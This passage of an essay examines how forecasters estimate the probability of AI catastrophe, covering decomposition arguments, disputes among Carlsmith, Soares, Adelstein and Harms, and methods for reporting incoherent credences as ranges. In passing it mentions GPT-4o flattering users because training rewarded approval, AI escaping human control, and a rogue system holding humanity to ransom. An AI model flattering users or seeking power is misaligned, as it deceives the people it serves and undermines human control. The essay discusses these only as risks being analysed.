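Kaufman also argued that the method usually works. Businesses predict how many people will buy a product by multiplying the proportions who get through each step, and he says this does much better than guessing the final proportion. However, a business can measure each proportion on thousands of customers, and no such measurements exist for the steps to an AI catastrophe. Experiments on estimation have also found that breaking an estimate into parts helps only under certain conditions.

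Carlsmith replies that refusing to decompose a claim can hide how many things it requires. Suppose someone predicts that next New Year's Day you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. Here one should estimate the probability of each part and multiply. He thinks arguments differ in how conjunctive they are (how many separate things must all be true), and the skill lies in dividing each one into its natural parts. If a common cause links the steps, it should be its own premise. For Silver's forecast, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

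An invented calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that Trump was a strong campaigner, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each stage, and an 80 per cent chance that he was a weak one, with a 40 per cent chance of passing each. Before the campaign, his chance of passing any particular stage is 51 per cent. Multiplying that figure six times gives 1.8 per cent, almost the same as Silver's answer. The correct probability is

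0.20 × 0.95⁶ + 0.80 × 0.40⁶ = 0.15

A candidate who has passed four stages is probably a strong campaigner, and his chance of passing the other two is 82 per cent. The decomposition by stages went wrong because it left out what the stages had in common, and a different decomposition corrects the error.

### Many routes to ruin

Soares also objects to Carlsmith's format. He thinks survival requires many things to go right, while ruin can come by many routes. To illustrate, he lists three things that humanity might need to survive to 2070: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Someone trying to sound moderate might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to 22.5 per cent.

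A person who accepted both this figure and Carlsmith's 5 per cent would have credences in survival and catastrophe that add up to 27.5 per cent instead of 100. Soares takes this kind of clash to show that the answer depends largely on which outcome is given the list of requirements. Carlsmith replied that the estimate from the list of three depends on the claim that survival requires all of them. If humanity had a 30 per cent chance of surviving without all three, the total chance of survival would be 22.5 + 77.5 × 0.30, or about 46 per cent.

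The same charge applies in reverse to anyone who lists routes to ruin. If each route gets a probability of 1/2 and the routes are treated as independent, the chance that at least one leads to ruin is 7/8 for three routes and 63/64 for six. Soares makes this calculation himself, to show that Carlsmith does not remove the bias by rewording his premises as reasons to expect survival. The result may be too high because the routes share a cause, because the compiler gives unlikely routes too much probability, or because the list leaves out ways people would respond.

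Soares has answered this charge elsewhere. He agrees that the obstacles to survival are correlated, because a society competent enough to overcome one is more likely to overcome the others. So however many obstacles he lists, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about how competent humanity will be. He thinks he is unlikely to be wrong about this, and cites the mishandling of COVID-19 in the United States as evidence.

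This argument is better than the list because people can look for evidence about competence without mentioning p(doom). Soares predicted in his comments on Carlsmith that governments would fail to ban dangerous virus research even after a pandemic that cost $10 trillion. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong public reactions to the much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. We can't tell from either case how governments would react to an AI accident, but both are evidence about the probability of a specific step.

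### The dispute over Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6 per cent

Other critics think the high overall estimates are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligent AI built with current methods would kill everyone. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, responded in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* by dividing their scenario into five stages and estimating the chance that each would prevent a catastrophe.

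| What could prevent catastrophe | Chance that it does, if the earlier stages have not | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods make them safe | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut them down | 60% | 3.2% |
| They are unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

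Adelstein points out that if five things each have a 90 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that they all go wrong is only 59 per cent. If each has an 80 per cent chance, it is about a third. He adds that people often commit the conjunction fallacy, giving a combination of events too much credence because they fail to multiply the probabilities. So he treats the number of controversial steps as a reason to doubt a confident prediction of doom.

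Psychology experiments unrelated to AI support the claim that people misjudge combinations in this way. But the multiplication does not show that any particular pessimist has made this mistake. Someone who gives each of the five failures a probability of 99 per cent gets 95 per cent for all of them, so a person can be coherent and almost certain of doom. To show that the 95 per cent is too high, Adelstein has to show that at least one of the 99 per cent estimates is too high.

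Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, accused Adelstein of all three of Yudkowsky's habits. Adelstein had already said that he avoided the fallacy by conditioning each stage on the failure of the earlier ones. Harms accepted that he was "not obviously committing the most obvious sins", but objected to his taking "the outside view on each step", meaning that he assigned each one a generic level of uncertainty. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99 per cent chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years. That sounds modest for any one year, but over the century it implies a 63 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone. The example is a good objection to generic figures, but it does not show that Adelstein's 70 or 60 per cent is generic.

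Harms also lists routes that the stages leave out. People could misuse an aligned system, a single rogue system could hold humanity to ransom while the others behave, or humans could gradually lose their influence. Part of this complaint is about scope, since Adelstein's 2.6 per cent covers only catastrophe from misaligned AI, and he gives misuse a separate 8 per cent. If the two don't overlap, his total is 10.6 per cent, about four times the figure people quote.

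The most useful part of the exchange is about the second stage. Adelstein had argued that today's models are friendly because developers reward behaviour that people like. Harms replied with cases of bad behaviour, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which began to flatter users because its training rewarded human approval. In conversation, Adelstein agreed that the models had been harmless more because they "weren't agentic", meaning that they did not pursue goals of their own, than because they were nice. That weakens one of his reasons for the 70 per cent he gave that stage. If he lowered it to 40 and changed nothing else, his final figure would double to 5.2 per cent.

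Harms later added a correction after a reader told him that Adelstein was probably using "reinforcement learning from human feedback", the name of one training method, as shorthand for ordinary alignment methods. Harms conceded that much of his section on the second stage might therefore fail. A complaint about a specific step can fail in this way because other people can check its claims. It is much harder to say what would refute the general charge of a multiple-stage fallacy, which the Doom Debates podcast episode *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* raised against Adelstein again in February 2026.

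Philosophers have also argued about single steps. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss "survival stories", ways humanity might avoid destruction by AI. In one, AI becomes extremely powerful but people succeed in aligning it. The three philosophers challenge this story on several grounds, including that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human ones. If their objections hold, the figures for Adelstein's second and third stages should be lower, but those for his fourth and fifth could stay the same.

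### Thorstad on weak support

The philosopher David Thorstad attacks the support for high estimates of existential risk. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he examines theorems that researchers have used to argue for instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power. He raises five challenges to the theorems and shows how these challenges arise in two models, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares and one by Alexander Turner and colleagues.

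This criticism applies to a specific step and doesn't depend on anyone's credences being inconsistent. If the challenges succeed, someone who believed in power-seeking AI because of the theorems should lower that credence and recalculate. But a failed proof isn't evidence that its conclusion is false, so someone whose credence rests on the behaviour of actual AI systems has no reason to change it.

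Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)*, on Reflective Altruism, discusses what he calls the nontrivial probability gambit. One of his examples comes from the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell. Thorstad had called the arguments for the "time of perils" hypothesis inconclusive. This hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity gets through the present period. Yetter-Chappell answered that the hypothesis does not need to be probable, because even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to matter.

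The premise behind the gambit is that a hypothesis deserves about 1 per cent unless someone has shown it to be vanishingly unlikely. This is incoherent as a general rule, because a person who gave 1 per cent to each of 150 mutually exclusive hypotheses would have credences that add up to 150 per cent. Reluctance to use extreme probabilities, which makes the estimate from a long chain of stages too low, can therefore make a direct estimate too high. Yetter-Chappell does not need the general rule if he has reasons to find this particular hypothesis credible, but those reasons then have to support the 1 per cent.

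### Whose number should yield

Someone who trusts a group of forecasters but holds a probability far from theirs has to revise either her trust or her probability. Carlsmith was in roughly this position when the superforecasters gave his six premises a joint probability of 1 per cent, compared with his 5 per cent. He updated towards them only somewhat, and gave three main reasons.

- The arguments in their written reviews had not moved him much.
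- He was unsure how far to defer to the bare numbers, especially on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record.
- He already knew that many thoughtful people put the risk lower than he did, and had partly allowed for it.

He added that his sixth premise, on whether the permanent disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, is largely an ethical question, and that skill at forecasting gives little authority on ethics.

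The third reason depends on a rule of probability. Carlsmith acknowledged that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower numbers had to reduce it at least a little. The more he expected lower numbers, the smaller the reduction should be. For example, suppose his estimate was 5 per cent, he thought there was an 80 per cent chance that their numbers would be lower than his, and he would have moved to 7 per cent if they were higher. His estimate after seeing lower numbers must then be 4.5 per cent, because 0.80 × 4.5 + 0.20 × 7 = 5. But he had not written down a forecast beforehand, so this defence relies on his memory of what he expected.

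Independent evidence supports his doubt about long-term questions, since accuracy on short-run questions has so far revealed almost nothing about who is right on long-run risks. His first reason is weaker, because he and the superforecasters disagree partly about whether the reviews contain good arguments. He also noted that the superforecasters' advantage may lie in how they weigh considerations, which is hard to put into words. He took the results, along with the views of academic economists and the evidence from markets, as a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning.

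Arguments about deference can also count against the pessimists. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* gives two reasons to take Yudkowsky's estimates seriously: he has probably thought about the subject longer than anyone else, and he developed many of the early arguments. It then presents evidence that he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction at each stage of his career. The essay's author later wrote that a second version should either drop the overall claim about how much to defer to him or defend it more explicitly.

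A record of overconfidence is evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability that doesn't depend on his p(doom). However, it does not show which part of his reasoning is wrong, which could be his timeline, his view of alignment or the way he combines them. Expertise is also limited as evidence. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to go into AI safety, so a high average p(doom) among safety researchers partly reflects who chose the field.

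### People who save as usual

Critics also point to behaviour. They ask why someone who says AI has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone before she retires is paying into a pension, and they usually conclude that she doesn't believe her number. But her credence conflicts with her choice only if we assume a theory of what she ought to do, and that theory might be what is wrong.

Take a simple model of saving. A person divides her wealth W between spending now and spending in retirement, has no other income, and reaches retirement with probability s. Suppose the satisfaction she gets from spending grows with its logarithm, so that each additional dollar matters less the more she spends. If she spends c now, she does best to maximise

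ln c + s ln(W − c)

Setting the slope to zero gives 1/c = s/(W − c), so she should save a fraction s/(1 + s) of her wealth. Any interest she earns leaves this fraction unchanged.

| Chance of catastrophe before she retires | Share of her wealth she should save |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 77% | 19% |

The table assumes that she would have no use for savings after a catastrophe. Even so, nobody could tell from her pension whether she put the risk at 5 or 20 per cent. The difference is 5 percentage points of her wealth, and people's saving varies by far more than that for other reasons. The invented forecaster's two estimates would differ even less in their effects, because they are for 2100 and not for her retirement. The argument from conduct has some force only against people with very high estimates for the next few decades. Someone who shares Soares's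 77 per cent and saves half of what she has does have something to explain.

The explanation may still be that she isn't acting on her beliefs. People smoke even though they know it is dangerous, and many savers stay in whatever scheme their employer chose. She may also think that if AGI doesn't go badly, it will probably go well, and that wealth will then matter a great deal, as Maresca's model of competitive saving suggests. In that case, a high credence in AGI would be a reason to save more.

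Some critics argue that the heads of AI companies would surely stop if they believed their products might kill their own children. But an executive who expects competitors to carry on may think that stopping would barely change the risk. Executives may also be describing how large the danger would be if nobody responded to it. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company Alphabet, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and said that he has faith in humanity to meet it. His conduct is consistent with believing that the risk would be high without a response but is low once the expected response is taken into account.

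Acting on AI risk does not show that someone's estimate is high either. Adelstein puts the risk at 2.6 per cent, calls that "totally fucking insane", and encourages his readers to look for jobs in alignment, as do many people whose estimates are thirty times higher.

Conduct is most informative when a person has said beforehand what she would do at each probability. Before Kaufman calculated his chances with cryonics, he set a threshold above which he would sign up, and his estimate came out below it. If he had then signed up anyway, he would at least have known that either his estimate or his threshold had to change. Few people who publish a probability of catastrophe have said how high it would have to be for them to stop paying into a pension.

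## Reporting the range of coherent possibilities

A forecaster can consider scoring rules, track records, market prices and critics' arguments and still have no good reason to reject one of her answers rather than another. She can then publish the contradiction along with the range of coherent views it leaves open, which she can find by dropping some of her numbers or loosening all of them.

### Keeping every completion

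In 1970 Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed a way to reason from premises that contradict one another. They considered every maximal consistent subset, meaning a consistent set of the premises that would become inconsistent if any other premise were added. Some conclusions follow from all of these subsets, and others from only some.

The same idea works for credences. A coherent completion keeps as many of the stated credences as are jointly coherent and fills in the rest. The forecaster has three completions, each of which replaces one of her numbers. The probability of catastrophe is 20 per cent if she drops her direct estimate and 5 per cent if she drops either of the other answers.

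In all three completions, the probability of AGI is at least 20 per cent, the probability of catastrophe is between 5 and 20 per cent, and the probability of catastrophe given AGI is between 6.25 and 25 per cent. She can publish those limits without deciding which answer is wrong.

She should not treat the completions as votes, because their number depends on which questions she has answered. Suppose she again divides her 0.05 into 0.02 for a catastrophe by 2060 and 0.03 for a later one. If she keeps her 0.80 and 0.25, she can keep only one of these two numbers. Two completions then give catastrophe 20 per cent and two give it 5, so the earlier two-to-one majority for 5 per cent becomes a tie. The range is still 5 to 20 per cent.

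### De Finetti's bounds on unstated probabilities

A completion may not fix every probability. Suppose the forecaster also gives 0.12 to a catastrophe in which AI escapes human control. A completion that keeps her direct estimate of 0.05 has to drop the 0.12. Her remaining credences imply only that the probability of this kind of catastrophe is between 0 and 0.05.

If someone's stated credences are coherent, the values she can coherently give to one more event form an interval. De Finetti called this general result the fundamental theorem of probability. The ends of the interval are the lowest and highest probabilities that any probability distribution matching her stated credences gives the new event.

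For example, someone might give 0.80 to AGI by 2100 and 0.30 to governments agreeing to halt AI development at some point before then. She has not considered whether both will happen. If x is the probability of both, the four possible outcomes have these probabilities:

- AGI and a halt: x
- AGI without a halt: 0.80 − x
- a halt without AGI: 0.30 − x
- neither: x − 0.10

None of these can be negative, so x must be between 0.10 and 0.30. If she gave it any value outside that interval, a bookmaker could combine bets on the three events to guarantee a profit.

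In *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability*, Nau (1981) also proves the theorem for conditional credences, except that any value is coherent if some distribution matching the stated credences gives the condition a probability of 0. Someone whose stated credences don't rule out a zero probability of AGI can therefore coherently assign any probability to catastrophe given AGI.

The theorem assumes that the starting credences are coherent. No probability distribution matches all three of the forecaster's answers, so she has to apply the theorem to each completion separately.

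### Widening every number until they fit

The forecaster could instead treat all her credences as rough. She turns each one into an interval and widens the intervals equally until some probability distribution fits inside them all. Her credences in the three outcomes add up to 85 per cent, so each interval must extend at least 5 percentage points above her credence. At exactly 5 points, only one distribution fits, and it gives catastrophe 10 per cent. A larger tolerance allows a range of probabilities for catastrophe.

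| Tolerance on each outcome | AGI by 2100 | AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 75% | 10% |
| 7.5 points | 72.5–80% | 5–12.5% |
| 10 points | 70–85% | 0–15% |
| 15 points | 65–95% | 0–20% |

Nau showed how to do this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum, given limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. One program finds the smallest tolerance that works. Others then find the lowest and highest probability of catastrophe at any larger tolerance.

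Nau also explains the tolerance in terms of betting. Suppose the forecaster charged a commission of 5 cents on every ticket she sold. The bookmaker would then pay $1 for all three tickets instead of 85 cents, and gain nothing. The smallest tolerance is the smallest commission that removes the sure win. If the forecaster is less confident of one price, she can charge a larger commission on that ticket, which gives that credence a wider interval.

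A conditional credence complicates the calculation because it is a ratio. Nau handles this by limiting the gap between 0.25 × P(AGI) and P(catastrophe) instead of the change in the 0.25. For the forecaster's original answers, the smallest tolerance is then 6.7 points, with AGI at 73.3 per cent and catastrophe at 11.7 per cent.

Nau tested the program on Lindley and colleagues' inconsistent estimates of how one of them would die. A tolerance of about 1.3 percentage points was enough to reconcile all seven numbers, and the probability of heart failure rose from 0.33 to 0.343.

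The answer depends on how we measure the widening. If the forecaster widens the odds by equal factors instead of the probabilities by equal amounts, the smallest tolerance gives catastrophe a probability of 6.8 per cent. If she widens each credence in proportion to its distance from 1, as Nau suggests for a bookmaker with limited funds, the probability is 11.6 per cent. Choosing the smallest tolerance is therefore another way of choosing a nearest coherent correction, and it requires the same choice of distance.

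### Conflict and imprecision

The two methods suit different problems. Suppose another forecaster, Gita, gives AGI 0.80 and says her evidence supports only a range for catastrophe given AGI, from 0.0625 to 0.25. Her range for catastrophe is 5 to 20 per cent, the same as for the first forecaster's completions, but Gita does not contradict herself.

Gita treats a probability of 12 per cent as a serious possibility, but none of the first forecaster's completions gives that figure. Gita needs to learn more about AI to narrow her range, whereas the first forecaster might narrow hers by finding that she copied a number wrongly.

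A similar difference arises when an organisation combines experts' ranges. *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities* (Nau, 1999) considers two simple methods. One keeps every distribution that any expert allows, so the set can only grow as experts are added, and it reflects the least informative opinions. The other keeps only the distributions that all the experts allow, so the set can only shrink, and it may be empty if they conflict. If one expert gives catastrophe a probability of 3 to 7 per cent and another gives it 15 to 25 per cent, no figure falls in both ranges. Publishing a range of 3 to 25 per cent would hide the fact that both experts reject every figure between 7 and 15 per cent.

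Nau's solution is to give each limit a confidence weight, which is the share of a fixed betting fund that the expert would risk at that price. The combined opinion stays usable even when the experts contradict one another, and the size of the contradiction is the share of the fund that an opponent could be sure of winning. In one example, one expert gives an event a probability of at most 0.4, another gives it at least 0.5, and an opponent can be sure of winning 5 per cent of the fund.

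If the first forecaster would risk her whole fund at each of her three prices, an opponent could guarantee a profit of 7 per cent of the fund, while Gita's opponent could guarantee none. If this guaranteed profit were published beside the range of 5 to 20 per cent, readers could tell which kind of uncertainty the range reflects.

### Deciding with a range

One objection to ranges is that they are too wide to guide action. A policymaker told that the risk is between 5 and 20 per cent may reasonably ask what to do about it.

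The forecaster may not need a single number. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units. A modest precaution costs 1 unit and would save 40 of the 100 if a catastrophe happened, while a strict one costs 6 and would save 70. The table gives the expected cost of each policy under her completions.

| Policy | If catastrophe has probability 5% | If catastrophe has probability 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 5 | 20 |
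| Modest precaution | 4 | 13 |
| Strict precaution | 7.5 | 12 |

The modest precaution is better than no precaution under every coherent way of resolving the forecaster's contradiction, so the policymaker can rule out doing nothing without settling it. But choosing between the modest and strict precautions requires settling it, because the strict one is better only if the risk is above 16.7 per cent.

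She only has to check the completions, not their mixtures. An expected cost is a sum of the outcomes' costs weighted by their probabilities, so a policy that has the lowest expected cost under every completion also has the lowest under every mixture of them.

In *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, Nau (1989) calls an option preferred if it is best under every distribution in the set, and preferable if it is best under at least one. With the widened intervals at 7.5 points, catastrophe has a probability of at most 12.5 per cent, so the modest precaution is preferred. With the completions, the modest and strict precautions are both preferable, but neither is preferred.

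The choice of 7.5 points is arguably arbitrary. Nau avoids such a choice by calculating how much the whole assessment must be loosened before each option becomes preferable. In his example with six options, two were preferable without any loosening. Three others needed loosening by about 0.03, 0.17 and 0.38 on his scale, and the last was never best under any distribution. The ranking still worked after the decision maker added exact probabilities that slightly contradicted one another.

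For the policymaker, the modest precaution is best at the smallest tolerance, 5 points. Doing nothing becomes preferable at 8.75 points and the strict precaution at 11.7. This conflicts with the ranking from the completions, under which doing nothing is never preferable. Widening the intervals allows probabilities of catastrophe below 2.5 per cent, although none of the forecaster's answers implies less than 5. Intervals therefore summarise her position poorly if she thinks one of her answers is badly wrong and the other two are about right, and better if she thinks all three are slightly off.

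Neither method guarantees a unique choice. Nau replies that if a person's beliefs are partly indeterminate, her preferred decision may be too, and that using mathematics to force a single answer would be arbitrary. The person can still examine her judgements further or consider factors she had left out, such as how easily she could reverse each policy.

### Scoring a range

Another objection is that nobody knows how to score a range for accuracy. The philosopher Jennifer Carr shows in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence* why it fails to measure from the member of the range closest to the truth, as we measure the distance to a park from its nearest edge. A range from 0 to 100 per cent always includes the truth value, so its penalty would always be zero, and everyone would do best to claim complete ignorance about everything uncertain.

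Averaging the penalties of the best and worst members creates the opposite problem. Under the quadratic rule, the range from 5 to 20 per cent has an average penalty of 0.771 if a catastrophe happens and 0.021 if it does not. Its midpoint, 12.5 per cent, has penalties of 0.766 and 0.016, so the single number receives a lower penalty than the range either way. Jason Konek allows unequal weights, which can favour ranges. Carr objects that the right width would then depend on how much a person values being close to the truth compared with avoiding error, not on her evidence.

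Carr's alternative measures accuracy by distance from the objective chance instead of from the truth. Suppose a factory's coins land heads with a chance of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and someone has no idea which kind she holds. Carr first rejects any set of credences that leaves out one of these chances. From the remaining sets, Carr then rejects those whose worst member is needlessly far from the possible chances. This leaves the range from 0.2 to 0.8. The order matters because applying the second test first would leave a single credence of 0.5.

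Carr, who doubts that evidence ever requires imprecise credences, offers this as the best case for them. It helps Gita only if she can say which chances of catastrophe her evidence leaves open, which is most of what forecasters disagree about. It doesn't fit the first forecaster. If her 5 per cent came from an arithmetic mistake, her completions include it because she reported it, not because her evidence leaves it open as a chance.

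But her completions are easier to score than a range because each is an ordinary set of probabilities, so a scorer can publish a separate penalty for each. She also can't lower her penalties by widening the range, since the completions come from the numbers she already stated.

### A sample report

The forecaster's published report could consist of four parts.

- **Stated numbers.** AGI by 2100 has a probability of 80 per cent. AI catastrophe by 2100 has a probability of 25 per cent if AGI arrives by then, and 5 per cent when asked about directly. All three answers use the same definitions and assume that AI catastrophe requires AGI.
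- **Broken constraint.** The probability of catastrophe should equal the product of the other two numbers, which is 20 per cent.
- **Completions.** The table below gives the three coherent sets that each keep two of the stated numbers.
- **Evidence.** Its last column lists findings that would favour each completion.

| Number given up | AGI | Catastrophe given AGI | Catastrophe | What would favour this completion |
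|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 80% | 25% | 20% | Finding that she made up the 5 per cent on the spot |
| Catastrophe given AGI | 80% | 6.25% | 5% | Increasingly capable AI systems staying under control in demanding tests |
| Timeline | 20% | 25% | 5% | AI progress stalling for decades |

The arrival of AGI would favour the two completions that give it an 80 per cent chance over the one that gives it 20 per cent, by a ratio of 4 to 1. Its absence would be weaker evidence for the low completion and would build up slowly. If the chance of AGI is the same every year from 2026, the probability of reaching 2050 without it is 93 per cent on the low timeline and 59 per cent on the high one, a ratio of about 1.6.

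If AGI arrived, though, the contradiction about catastrophe would remain. The three completions would then put the probability of catastrophe at 25, 6.25 and 25 per cent, in the order of the table. The completion in which she gives up her timeline would move from the low end of the range to the high end. Readers could not work out this change if she published only "5 to 20 per cent".

### Current practice in AI risk modelling

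Organisations that model AI risk in detail usually publish a distribution instead. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the approach that the non-profit SaferAI developed for AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each step of an attack, experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. The modellers fit a probability curve to each answer, draw thousands of random values and combine them in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which.

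Each draw takes all its values from one expert, which avoids the false contradictions that come from taking the median of each answer separately. But the network calculates the total risk from the steps without using the expert's own estimate of the total, so it cannot show whether that estimate conflicts with the expert's other answers. If the forecaster supplied only her 0.80 and 0.25, the model would return about 20 per cent and leave out her own estimate of 5 per cent.

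A mixture can also hide a contradiction. If the modellers treated her three completions as the views of three experts and drew from them equally, the average probability of catastrophe would be 10 per cent, which none of the completions gives.

Murray and colleagues mention methods that represent beliefs as intervals but reject them because the calculations can be demanding. That is a fair concern for a model with tens of parameters, each estimated at several levels of AI capability, but not for an argument with three numbers or for Carlsmith's six premises.

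Others in the field are more open to publishing several answers. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, draw on a workshop of 22 experts, who increasingly agreed that the field will need many models instead of one. Disagreement between models shows which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues add that agreement about which measures work best may matter more for decisions than agreement about the exact risk. In the forecaster's case, a modest precaution is better than none under every completion.

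They also point out that different uses need different figures. Someone setting a limit on acceptable risk may want a cautious upper estimate, which for the forecaster is 20 per cent, while someone deciding which measures to fund first may need only a rough direction. Weather forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy, but models of AI catastrophe have no record of predictions to judge them by.

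Risk modellers could reveal contradictions with little extra effort by asking each expert to estimate the total probability directly, as well as the probability of each step. Good Judgment did this with the superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument, and their answers revealed contradictions in four of the forecasts.
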